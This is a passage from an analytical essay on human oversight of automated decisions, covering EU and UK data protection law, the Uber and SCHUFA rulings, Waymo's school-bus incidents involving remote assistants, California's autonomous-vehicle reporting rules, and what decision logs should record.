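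After SCHUFA, an organisation can't assume that the last person to act is the one who decides. It is less clear how far the ruling extends. The Court did not say how strong the reliance on a score must be, and the gap it wanted to close arose because one company calculated the score and another used it. An ambulance service that runs dispatch software itself could argue that it has no such gap, because it both produces the recommendation and acts on it. A court might reply that a recommendation that settles the outcome is a decision, whoever produces it.

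A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that the supervisor relied heavily on the AI's advice, since the supervisor might have made the same choices unaided. The Swedish dispatch trial hid the advice at random, so it could estimate how much of the agreement the advice produced, and its results imply about a third. Few organisations have such a figure, but any that can safely hide the advice in a random sample of cases could get one.

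### Uber's two reviewers

Uber lost a case about human review in 2023, although it said two people had reviewed each decision. The company had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Its software applied dozens of rules to detect suspicious activity, and two members of its risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's output. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, the first court to hear the case accepted this as human intervention because the two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account.

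On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the ruling, Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them respond. The account adds that Uber's messages to the drivers didn't specify what they had done. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber failed to show that the risk team's work in Kraków was much more than a "purely symbolic act". The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a blocked driver and based its decision on that conversation.

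In the fourth driver's case, however, the court found it plausible that a person had really intervened, because Uber had interviewed the driver before closing the account. As a result, the driver also lost the claim to information about the automated decision. Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the court limited the right to such information to solely automated decisions. He thinks this is too narrow, because software can be crucial to a decision that a person formally makes. He prefers the view of the Austrian regulator, which in 2020 ordered disclosure about a decision that was not solely automated.

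The court was right to want examples and figures. Unless the software never makes a mistake, a real review of hundreds of fraud alerts should clear some drivers. The interview is weaker evidence, because it shows that a person spoke to the driver but not that this person was able and willing to keep the account open. In emergency dispatch, such a conversation would show almost nothing, because call-takers speak to callers whether or not they question the software.

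A much larger case concerns decisions that no one reviewed. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million over account suspensions between 2018 and 2022, following complaints from 171 French drivers. Software had automatically suspended drivers who were suspected of fraud or had low customer ratings, and had permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The French regulator CNIL, which worked on the case, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber told Reuters that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The company has appealed, and the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* notes that there is no final court decision yet.

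The fine covers temporary suspensions as well as permanent ones, so a company can't rely on a person reviewing the case later. If the software suspends a driver on Monday and someone reviews the case on Thursday, the driver has already lost income. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have reviewed the decisions first.

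Prior review of that kind is hardly possible when software assigns rides, because the software makes too many decisions too quickly. WIE International, a Dutch foundation, is suing Uber over these decisions. *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from its summons, alleges that Uber's software decides which driver gets each ride, and how much the ride pays, without human involvement and in breach of Article 22. The foundation wants the court to stop the practice and award damages. If the court agrees that ride allocation affects drivers significantly enough, the case will depend on the exceptions, especially whether automating the decision is necessary for the contract.

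### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the law moved from a general prohibition to a more permissive system with safeguards. Organisations that automate significant decisions must tell the people affected and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter conditions remain for health data and other sensitive information.

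The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The separate UK rules on police data now use the same definition. In its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the data protection regulator (ICO) says the person should review the decision when this can still affect the outcome, be able to influence it, have the authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take account of the relevant data. The list doesn't mention protection from penalties for disagreeing, although the ICO says it is not exhaustive.

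The person must do this for every decision, before it takes effect. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as involvement either. The ICO also tells organisations to keep a record of how the person was involved. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, lists the guidance as forthcoming.

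The ICO has applied this approach to recruitment. Most of the employers it spoke to believed that their software only supported decisions, because hiring managers reviewed the scores and selected the candidates. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* finds that, in practice, many managers focused on high scorers. In its case study, a manager reads the answers of candidates marked green but only glances at those marked red before rejecting them. The red rejections are solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button. A manager can therefore take a real part in the decisions about some candidates but not others.

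If dispatch software decided the cases where it was confident and left the rest to dispatchers, the software's decisions would count as solely automated under the ICO's approach. A UK ambulance service could adopt this design only if it met the conditions for health data and provided the safeguards. One of those safeguards, the right to contest a decision, is of little use to a patient who is waiting for an ambulance.

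### Duties that apply even when a person decides

Many duties in the EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 apply whether a decision was solely automated or only supported by software, so a platform can't escape them by adding a nominal supervisor. At least every two years, platforms must assess, with workers' representatives, how these decisions affect the people who work through the platform. They must also employ enough people to oversee the systems, with the competence, training and authority to override them. The directive protects these supervisors from dismissal or discipline for doing so, which safeguards their freedom to disagree more directly than any other test here.

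Only a human being may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or take a decision that causes equivalent harm. Workers can request an explanation of decisions that software took or supported, and the platform must give written reasons for the most serious ones. If a worker asks for a review, the platform must send a substantiated reply within two weeks. Nobody could approve every ride allocation, but the periodic assessment at least makes someone look for patterns.

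Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, so a platform's exact duties depend on the country. If a state is late, a worker generally can't enforce the Directive directly against a private company. The Directive is less specific than the UK guidance about how carefully the person must consider a suspension. A tired employee who confirms a suspension every five seconds may meet the requirement that a human being make the decision, but a court could still find that the platform had not provided effective oversight.

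Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate, these people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, notice problems, disregard or reverse its output and stop it safely. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For uses such as emergency dispatch, these duties start in December 2027.

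Neither article requires proof that the supervisor considered a particular case or ever disagreed. Article 14 names automation bias but requires only that the design help supervisors stay aware of it. A dispatch room could therefore formally comply by using reminders and training, which have a poor record of reducing that bias. The Act's rules on explanations are harder to avoid than the GDPR's, because Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of significant decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most Annex III systems, even if a person made the final choice.

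### The supervisor who nearly always agrees

The tests require different evidence:

| Test | What it requires | Evidence an organisation would need |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, after SCHUFA | Software that does not in effect settle the outcome | Choices made with and without the advice |
| Amsterdam Court of Appeal | Review that visibly influences decisions | Contact with the people affected, and cases in which reviewers cleared someone |
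| UK law, on the ICO's draft guidance | Real consideration of every case before the decision takes effect | A record of what the person examined, when, and what they could change |
| Platform Work Directive | A human decision on accounts, and overseers who can safely disagree | Staffing, training, override powers, written reasons and periodic assessments |
| AI Act Articles 14 and 26 | A system that people can oversee, and a capable person to do it | Design documents, training records and working controls |

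Suppose two people each review the same 100 fraud alerts for a delivery platform, and two of the alerts are wrong. The first reviewer reads the trip records, calls the courier when something is unclear, and clears only the two innocent couriers. The second spends five seconds on each alert and clears two couriers roughly at random. Both agree with the software 98 per cent of the time.

If the employer has trained both reviewers and given them the authority to overrule the software, it might satisfy Article 26 of the AI Act with either of them. Only the first reviewer meets the UK test. The first would also do better in court in Amsterdam, because the employer could point to two cleared couriers and a list of phone calls. But if the software had made no mistakes that month, an equally careful reviewer would have cleared nobody, and the employer would have to rely on the list of phone calls.

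SCHUFA is most difficult for the careful reviewer, because almost every alert leads to suspension. The platform would have to show that the reviewer decided from the trip records and not from the alert. It would have strong evidence if the reviewer had recorded a first judgment before seeing the software's conclusion. The time spent on each case is useful only as a minimum, since a person can leave a file open for ten minutes without reading it.

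None of these tests sets a minimum rate of disagreement, and none should, because a quota would force careful reviewers to clear couriers who had committed fraud. Planted errors would be a fairer test. If the platform mixed 20 false alerts into the queue, and suspended nobody when a reviewer confirmed one, the first reviewer should clear most of them and the second almost none.

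## What counts as a human intervention?

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. A driverless Waymo taxi coming the other way stopped, as Texas law requires, and sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

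This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator. There was no crash. Three other cars passed the bus before the Waymo sent its question, a fourth passed before the assistant replied, and a fifth passed after the Waymo did. The findings are preliminary, and the report does not give a probable cause or describe what the assistant could see or how long they had to look. Investigators have since added an incident of 25 March to the case, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

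### A wrong answer after a software fix

Waymo had already changed its software to stop its cars passing school buses. Austin's school district had reported at least 19 violations since the start of the school year, and on 10 December 2025 the company filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) explains that the defect could make a car pass a bus after first slowing or stopping. Waymo says it had finished installing the recall's software update by 17 November, so the car on East Oltorf Street should have had it.

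In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified came after the update. This is only weak evidence that the fix failed, because the update arrived about three months into the school year and most of the school days also came after it. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the total number of incidents is hidden. Without that total, and the number of stopped buses the cars met before and after the update, outsiders can't tell whether the incident rate went up or down.

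Waymo's defence has the same gap. Its chief safety officer said that none of the incidents involved a collision and that he was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Five ordinary cars passed the bus on East Oltorf Street, so human drivers don't set a high standard, but comparing the two requires knowing how many stopped buses each group met. The company also says it has had no citations since March, but the number of citations doesn't show how many buses its cars passed.

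To find the causes of the later incidents, NHTSA will need to know how often a remote assistant took part. A count of passed buses doesn't separate cases where the car failed to detect the stop arm from cases where it flagged uncertainty, asked a person and got the wrong answer. Better recognition software helps with the first kind of failure but does much less for the second.

### Did the assistant intervene?

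The assistant's answer very probably decided what happened, even though the assistant didn't intervene in the everyday sense of stepping in. The car stopped, asked for help and steered by itself. In Chiodo and colleagues' terms, the car's question was a real query if the car would have stayed where it was after a "Yes". Waymo could check this by replaying the scene.

The wording of the question also hid how much depended on the answer. The question was whether the signals were active, rather than whether the car could pass a bus full of children. But a driver must legally wait if the signals are active, so that fact determines whether the car may pass. An assistant working through a queue of pictures might not think of the reply as a driving decision.

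Other inputs look more like interventions but matter less. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car braked but still struck a child near an elementary school, causing minor injuries. The NTSB found that an assistant in Novi called 911 and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb. Giving directions seems a bigger step than saying "No", but these directions played no part in the collision.

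The size of an input is therefore a poor guide to its effect, and "intervention" has no settled meaning. Rule-makers choose which kinds of human input each rule counts, and California has just changed which kinds it counts.

### What California stopped counting

Under California's 2018 rules, companies testing self-driving cars had to report some disengagements to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) each year. A disengagement is any switching off of a vehicle's automated mode. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a company had to report a disengagement if the technology had failed, or if safety required a test driver to take control immediately. In a driverless car, it had to report switching the technology off for the safety of passengers or the public. Companies with a deployment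 permit, which lets them offer a commercial service, did not have to report disengagements in that service.

The DMV dropped these reports in the rules it adopted on 28 April 2026. A takeover now counts only if it passes each of these steps:

1. A test driver is in the car.
2. The driving system, or another part of the vehicle, malfunctions so that the system can't reliably keep driving.
3. The test driver takes over in response to that malfunction.

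The official name for the event in step 2 is a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure"; "system failure" will do here.

According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they mixed failures with routine and precautionary takeovers. Suppose one test driver takes over outside a school every morning as a precaution, while another never takes over because they are looking at their phone. The first driver's company reports hundreds of disengagements and the second's reports none, so anyone who ranks the companies by that number will prefer the wrong one. A company that cares about its ranking will also tell its drivers to wait longer before taking over.

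The industry wanted this change. The California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* records that commenters said the old reports could be burdensome and asked to report system failures instead. The department overstated the case for the change by describing the old duty as covering any deactivation, including routine ones. Under the definition that the Assembly gives, a driver who switched the system off at the end of a shift had nothing to report. The definition was harder to apply to precautionary takeovers, because companies could disagree about when safety "required" one.

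The narrower measure is also hard to apply, because the word "malfunction" is ambiguous. Suppose a test car's system misclassifies a stopped school bus as a parked lorry, and the car keeps going until the test driver brakes. Every sensor and computer worked as intended, so the company could argue that nothing malfunctioned. But the definition includes cases where the system's driving is "degraded or inhibited", so the DMV could argue that this was a system failure.

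Such mistakes are among the most important to catch. *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (Koopman, 2025) describes the weak point of machine learning as overconfidence in unusual situations that the system doesn't recognise as unusual. A test driver's takeover may be the only sign that this has happened. The old rules would have counted the takeover at the bus, because safety required it. The DMV could close the gap by stating that a dangerously wrong decision counts as a system failure even when all the equipment works.

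A separate report on hard braking may reveal some of these near misses. Companies with testing permits must report when a car in automated mode brakes harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and loses at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles per hour). But the requirement applies only on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more, which leaves out many streets near schools. The report also doesn't record what a person did.

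### When a stopped car counts

Driverless cars have no test driver to take over, so California counts immobilisations instead. An immobilisation happens when a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane on a public road and can't continue, and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away, either at the scene or remotely. Companies must report immobilisations of cars in commercial service as well as those being tested. They must state how many minutes the car stood there, what staff tried before a person drove it, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on a railway track, and whether several of the company's cars were stuck at once.

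These details are useful to an ambulance service, but the definition depends on how the stop ends. A car is immobilised if someone has to retrieve or drive it, so a car that a driver moves after two minutes counts, while one that blocks a lane for ten minutes and then drives on after input from an assistant doesn't.

This could matter a great deal when many cars fail at once. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. The city's dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and waited on hold for 53 minutes during one call. The Assembly uses the blackout as an example of immobilisation, but according to its briefing, the cars eventually completed their trips and returned to the depot. Any car that did so without a human driver falls outside the definition, however long it stood in the road. A simple remedy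 would be to report every stop in a traffic lane that lasts longer than, say, two minutes, and how it ended.

The measures cover different events, and the one that catches the Austin answer is the broadest of them:

| Event | Old disengagement | System-failure takeover | Immobilisation | Any human input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test driver takes over after a sensor fails | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
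| Test driver takes over from a working car as a precaution | Arguable | No | No | Yes |
| Driverless car blocks a lane until someone drives it away | Probably, in testing | No | Yes | Yes |
| Driverless car blocks a lane until an assistant answers | No | No | No | Yes |
| Assistant answers "No" and the car passes a school bus | No | No | No | Yes |

If the Austin event had happened in San Francisco, it would therefore not have appeared in the DMV's new counts, and probably not in the crash reports either, since there was no crash. The DMV might still have learned of it from a police officer, if one had been there, because officers can now issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The DMV can also ask a company for information about a particular incident, but only if it already knows about the incident. The state's Public Utilities Commission has its own requirements for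 robotaxi companies, which the new rules don't change (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy Duty Deployment While Imposing*, 2026).

### Drivers and assistants

California regulates the people who help self-driving cars remotely, although it doesn't count their responses. Its rules distinguish remote assistants from remote drivers, who do some or all of the driving in real time. An assistant may advise a car in a situation it can't handle, or give it a new goal, such as a place to pull over, but may not steer or brake it.

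Only the remote driver needs a permit from the DMV. The department planned to require one for assistants too but dropped the plan after companies objected. It reasoned that a permit is mainly a way to monitor someone's driving record, and that an assistant offers guidance while the vehicle "retains continuous control of the driving function". It also said that assistants change jobs often, so individual permits would burden the companies. An assistant still needs a valid driving licence, and the company must train and certify them for each type of request they handle. The licence can be foreign, so assistants can work from abroad. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* applies the same requirements to cars in commercial service.

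The line between a remote driver and a remote assistant is not entirely clear. The California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), the January draft of the rules, includes recognising and classifying objects and events in the driving task, along with steering and braking. Anyone who performs "part or all" of that task in real time is a remote driver. Taken literally, that includes a person who decides whether a waiting bus has its signals on. A court would probably still call that person an assistant, because the definition of an assistant covers this kind of help. But then the need for a permit depends on the form of the input, such as a word or a turn of the wheel, rather than its consequences.

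Koopman rejects the idea that assistants have no responsibility for safety. He reports that in San Francisco an assistant told a Waymo car that a red light was green, and the car entered the junction and had a mishap with a vehicle that had the right of way. No one was seriously injured. He points out that whoever decides to enter a junction on red is normally the driver. He thinks that for current systems, any assistance that involves the car moving should probably count as driving.

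Koopman's *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants* also proposes finer categories. It lists six roles, each with its own part in safety: operator (by which he means a driver), supervisor, decider, responder, standby and maintainer. Going by the names, the person in Novi was a decider when the car sent its question about the bus, and might have been a responder an hour later. A regulator that used such categories could set requirements for each kind of work instead of arguing over whether all remote staff are drivers.

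The companies reply that the car stays in control and treats the assistant's answer as advice, which it can reject. Koopman calls their letters on this to the US senator Edward Markey "really problematic", because they imply that the person has no responsibility for safety. The ability to reject answers does offer some protection, since a car that can see cross traffic can refuse to enter a junction even if the assistant tells it to. But a car usually asks for help because its own evidence isn't good enough, which is also when it has the least reason to reject a wrong answer. The cars in Austin and San Francisco both acted on wrong answers. Companies could show how much protection the ability to reject answers offers by feeding wrong ones to the software in simulation and publishing the share it rejects.

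A car can control its own movements while a person decides a fact that its next movement depends on. Accepting this doesn't require blaming the assistant, and Koopman himself warns against blaming every crash on "semi-disposable" staff, especially if they live in another country. A permit might not have helped much in Austin, because a clean driving record is weak evidence that someone can read a bus's signals on a screen. An employer would probably learn more from regular tests with recorded school bus stops.

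### Three counts of the same thousand calls

Dispatch rooms have the same problem of definition. In the earlier example of 1,000 calls, the dispatcher made 16 overrides and corrected eight of the software's 20 errors. If the dispatcher also had to approve every other recommendation, the number of interventions is 1,000, 16 or 8, depending on the definition:

| What counts as an intervention | Number | A way to raise it | A way to lower it |
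|---|---|---|---|
| Any human input | 1,000 | Require a click at several stages of each call | Treat silence as approval |
| Any override | 16 | Make the software's default recommendation worse | Have dispatchers correct the software's inputs instead |
| An override that corrects an error | 8 | Judge doubtful cases in the dispatcher's favour | Investigate fewer cases |

Organisations prefer a higher or lower count of interventions depending on what they want to prove. An ambulance service that wants to show that people are in charge will prefer a count of 1,000, while a robotaxi company that wants to show its cars drive themselves would prefer one close to zero.

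Counting any input as an intervention produces the measure that is easiest to manipulate, because the organisation designs the interface. If the dispatch software sent help automatically after four seconds of silence, the count could fall from 1,000 to 16 without changing any decision. Pressure to lower the count is more dangerous with robotaxis. Koopman warns that measuring how often cars request help is bad for safety if managers press for fewer requests, because a car that should have requested help may instead do something dangerous.

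Counting overrides misses what people do before the final recommendation, although it seems a better way to measure human influence. Suppose the software mishears a caller, the dispatcher corrects the transcript, and the recommendation changes from "nurse line" to "ambulance". The dispatcher accepts it, and the log shows another agreement, even though the correction may have saved the patient's life. An override count also misses the Austin answer, because the car asked an open question and the assistant had no recommendation to override.

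The count of eight comes closest to what the public wants to know, but it is the hardest to produce because someone has to judge from the outcome record which responses were wrong. It also leaves out the errors that the dispatcher let through, and it can fall when the software improves. If the software firm fixed all 20 errors, the dispatcher would have nothing to correct, and a count of zero would look like a failure of supervision.

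California's system-failure measure resembles this last count because it includes a takeover only when something went wrong with the machine. It has the same weaknesses. The company makes the first judgment about what went wrong, and the measure leaves out failures that no test driver responded to.

### What to publish together

No single definition survives an organisation that wants to look good, but several numbers published together are harder to bend. A useful set would be:

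- **Requests:** how often the system asked a person for approval, information or help.
- **Answers:** how many of those requests a person answered in time.
- **Failures to answer:** how many ran out of time, or ended because the system gave up waiting.
- **Overrides:** how many there were, with unprompted ones listed separately.
- **A denominator:** the number of calls, trips or miles in which all this happened.

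Requests should equal answers plus failures to answer, so the totals won't match if an organisation leaves out calls that its staff never looked at. In the dispatch example, suppose that the system now approves 300 of the 1,000 requests automatically because the dispatcher is too busy to answer. There are still 16 overrides, which is 1.6 per cent of all calls but 2.3 per cent of the 700 decisions that a person made. The 300 unanswered requests also appear in the figures.

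Robotaxi companies have so far refused to publish such rates, so the figures for these two fleets are invented:

| Per million miles | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Answers | 9,990 | 900 |
| Failures to answer | 10 | 100 |
| Overrides of the car's proposed action | 400 | 36 |

Fleet B's cars request help a tenth as often as Fleet A's, a figure its owner would naturally advertise. But one in ten of Fleet B's requests goes unanswered, compared with one in a thousand of Fleet A's, which suggests that Fleet B's owner has cut staff too far. In both fleets, assistants override about 4 per cent of the proposals they answer. Fleet B's cars may request help less often because they drive better or because they continue when they should request it, and these figures don't show which. Finding out requires a count of the cars' errors, such as running red lights, over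 the same miles.

The choice of denominator needs care too. Miles suit a general comparison, but a car can drive a million motorway miles without meeting a stopped school bus. For a known hazard, the natural denominator is the number of encounters with it, in this case stopped buses with their signals on. Companies' counts may be incomplete, because a car that fails to recognise a bus won't record meeting one. Cameras on the buses, like those the Austin bus had pointed at passing traffic, can fill part of that gap.

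Even the full set would have made the Austin event look like good service, because it would have shown one request, one prompt answer, no override and no failure to answer. Someone has to check whether the answers were right. A company could draw a random sample of cases each month, have a second person judge each one from the recording without seeing the original answer, and publish the share of answers that were wrong. Because a wrong answer about a school bus can kill a child, while one about a parked van usually causes a few minutes' delay, the company should sample questions about school buses, red lights and emergency vehicles more heavily and report them separately.

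## What must be recorded to reconstruct a decision?

A reviewer can judge a past decision fairly only if the record contains the information the decision-maker had at the time. In the Austin school bus case, the NTSB's preliminary report does not establish whether the assistant misread a clear picture or guessed from an unclear one. Better pictures would help only in the second case.

A decision log is the record of what the system received, recommended and displayed, and what the supervisor then did. After a failure, an investigator needs it to answer six questions:

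- What did the system know when it made its recommendation?
- What did it recommend?
- What did the supervisor see?
- How long did the supervisor have?
- What did the supervisor do?
- Which version of the software was running?

Engineers already record much of what a system received and produced, because they need it to fix faults. They have less reason to record what the supervisor saw on screen or how long the supervisor took to click, since neither helps them debug the model, and current rules give them little further reason to do so.

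### What the AI Act and the standards ask for

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, monitor the product once it is on the market, and monitor its operation in use. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* lists required contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. Those logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. Article 12 requires a record of the human reviewer only for this use, and even then the log doesn't have to show what the reviewer saw or how long they looked.

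Providers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the same duty for deployers. Both duties cover only logs that the AI system generates automatically. If the ambulance service's own dispatch system records the dispatcher's click, and the AI product only feeds that system, the service could argue that the AI Act doesn't require it to keep that record. It might then comply with the Act and still lack the record of human involvement that the ICO wants from UK organisations.

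*ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes software that looks for gaps in a company's compliance with the Act. The software treats six log fields as mandatory: the system's identity, a timestamp, a reference to the input, the output, the operator's identity, and any risk flags. It also looks for logs that can't be tied to a software version. Article 12 doesn't list these fields for dispatch software, though they are sensible. However, the list has no field for what the operator saw or did.

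Two technical standards are supposed to supply the detail that the Act leaves out. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international one describes how to log AI systems in general, while the European one builds on it and connects it to the Act. In June 2026 the international standard was in final draft and the European one was out for comment. A distributor's page lists the European standard, *AI trustworthiness framework* from the European standards body CEN, for publication on 30 May 2027, six months before the duties start. The schedule leaves little room for further delay because the draft went out for comment 15 months late.

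If the EU cites the European standard in its Official Journal, providers who follow it will be presumed to comply with the matching parts of the AI Act, so they will have little legal reason to log anything the standard omits. The draft standard defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct how the system was functioning, well enough to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A dispatch system could pass that test on every call even if the dispatcher accepted every recommendation without reading it. The draft's examples of events are changes in sensor readings, processor use, accuracy, security status and data quality. Its only heading about people covers those who review biometric matches.

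A provider who wanted to log the supervisor could still find support in the draft, because its definition of an event includes an expected change that doesn't happen. That would cover a dispatcher's failure to answer.

The international draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), covers the person's role more fully. Its types of log entry include a "user override event" and screenshots, and human oversight is one of its three groups of triggers for logging. Relying on interventions as the trigger is risky, however. In the example of 1,000 calls, a log that made an entry only when the dispatcher overrode the software would contain 16 entries about the dispatcher but nothing about how the other 12 software errors got through.

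### What a car records about its driver

Vehicle rules are more specific. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which a car drives itself on motorway-style roads while a person in the driver's seat stays ready to take over. The version in force from January 2023, published by the UN commission UNECE, requires a recorder that stores each change of driving mode and the reason for it. The entries show whether the driver overrode the system with the steering wheel, accelerator or brake, and why the car asked the driver to take over, for example because of a system failure, an unfastened seat belt or an unresponsive driver. Investigators must also be able to identify the software version at the time of each event. A separate device, the event data recorder covered by UNECE's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021), records crash data.

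The lane-keeping system can't switch on unless its recorder is working. If a log failed, an ambulance service could hardly refuse calls, but it could switch off the software's advice and let dispatchers work unaided until the log was working again.

The recorder captures the driver's actions much better than their attention. If the car detects that the driver isn't available, it warns them for up to 15 seconds before asking them to take over. The recorder has to store the request but not the warning. A driver who stops paying attention nine times in an hour and responds to each warning may therefore leave no record of it, although that history would help an investigator understand a tenth lapse. The recorder also doesn't have to store the gaze direction or head movement that the car checks.

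The recorder's timestamps are also too coarse for some accidents, because they are in whole seconds and accurate only to within one second. In the 2018 Uber crash, the warning came 0.2 seconds before impact and the driver took the wheel 0.18 seconds after the warning. This recorder would probably give both events the same timestamp. The rules require it to preserve their order, so an investigator would know that the warning came first, but not whether the driver had a fifth of a second to react or most of a second.

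These limits partly reflect the recorder's purpose. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle rule-making, a UN working party agreed that the recorder's main purposes were to monitor safety performance and to identify when the automated system was in control. The working party accepted that others might use the data to settle liability, but did not design the recorder for that.

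The global regulations on automated driving that UN members adopted in June 2026 also require a recorder in driverless cars (UN News, 2026). According to GlobalAutoRegs, a UN expert group agreed during drafting to require pictures from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. Pictures could show whether a bus had its stop arms out, but there was no collision in Austin, so they would help in a case like that only if the trigger covers more than crashes. The company also needs to store what the remote assistant saw, because the car's recorder stores what the cameras captured, and those images may reach the assistant's screen in another state late or at lower quality.

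### One accepted error, field by field

The following record, with invented details, is for one of the 12 errors that the dispatcher accepted in the example of 1,000 calls. A man phones because his wife has stomach pain and feels sick. A call-taker talks to him while the dispatcher, at another desk, decides what to send. At 14:03:01 the husband adds that her jaw aches and she is sweating, which can be signs of a heart attack.

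| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case and supervisor | Call 617; dispatcher code D-14 |
| Software and settings | Version 8.3; recommends an ambulance at 30% risk or above, a threshold set by the ambulance service |
| Input used | Transcript up to 14:02:50.4 |
| Output | Risk 22%; "nurse line" |
| Screen | "Stomach pain, nausea. Suggest nurse line." Risk figure not shown |
| Age of displayed data | 22.0 seconds |
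| Default option | "Nurse line" already selected; one key accepts it, while "ambulance" takes three clicks and a typed reason |
| Other information | Live call audio available; dispatcher did not open it |
| Workload | Six calls waiting |
| Recommendation shown | 14:03:12.4 |
| Dispatcher's response | Accepted at 14:03:16.5, after 4.1 seconds |
| Stated reason | None; the form asks for one only after an override |
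| Action carried out | Nurse line's phone system received the call at 14:03:17.2 |

By comparing this record with the recording of the call, an investigator can see that the husband mentioned his wife's jaw 11 seconds before the recommendation appeared, but that the software was using an older transcript. An engineer can then run version 8.3 on the full transcript. If it recommends "ambulance", the delay caused the software's error. If it still recommends "nurse line", the fault lies in the model or in the 30 per cent threshold.

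If the log had no timestamps for the transcript or the displayed data, the investigator would see a recommendation that didn't account for the reported aching jaw, but couldn't tell whether the software had given that report too little weight or had never received it. The provider would probably blame a slow network, and the ambulance service would blame the model.

The engineer's test proves little without the version number, because the provider may have since updated the software, and a correct answer from version 8.4 doesn't show what version 8.3 would have done. The record should also include the threshold, which contributed to the error. If the service had set it at 20 per cent, the same risk score would have triggered an ambulance dispatch.

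Recording what the screen showed protects the dispatcher from blame in hindsight. If the log stored only the software's output, a reviewer might conclude that the dispatcher had ignored a 22 per cent risk, which is high for a patient about to be sent to a nurse, when the dispatcher never saw the number. The live audio field can count against the dispatcher, because it shows that they could have listened and didn't. Without it, a reviewer couldn't tell whether the dispatcher had no other information or had it and didn't use it.

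The log needs to record workload alongside response time. A response in 4.1 seconds might come from an expert with an obvious case or from someone with six callers waiting, and the best way to tell is to compare it with the same dispatcher's responses on quiet shifts. The log also needs to record the default option, or nobody can test whether the form's design pushed the dispatcher towards "nurse line". The record shows that accepting the default took one key, while choosing another option took three clicks and some typing, which is a large difference when other calls are waiting.

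The supervisor's stated reason for a decision is the field managers are most likely to want, but it is probably the least reliable. People who must type a reason soon settle on a stock phrase. Requiring a reason only for overrides also discourages people from overriding. A fairer design would require one for a small random sample of both overrides and approvals.

A sparse log might contain only the call number, the time, "nurse line" and "accepted". That entry would look the same whether the network was slow, the model was weak, the threshold was badly chosen, the dispatcher was hurried or the form discouraged disagreement. It would also look the same if a trained dispatcher had considered the case and agreed, which is the explanation that suits management best.

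### Clocks that disagree

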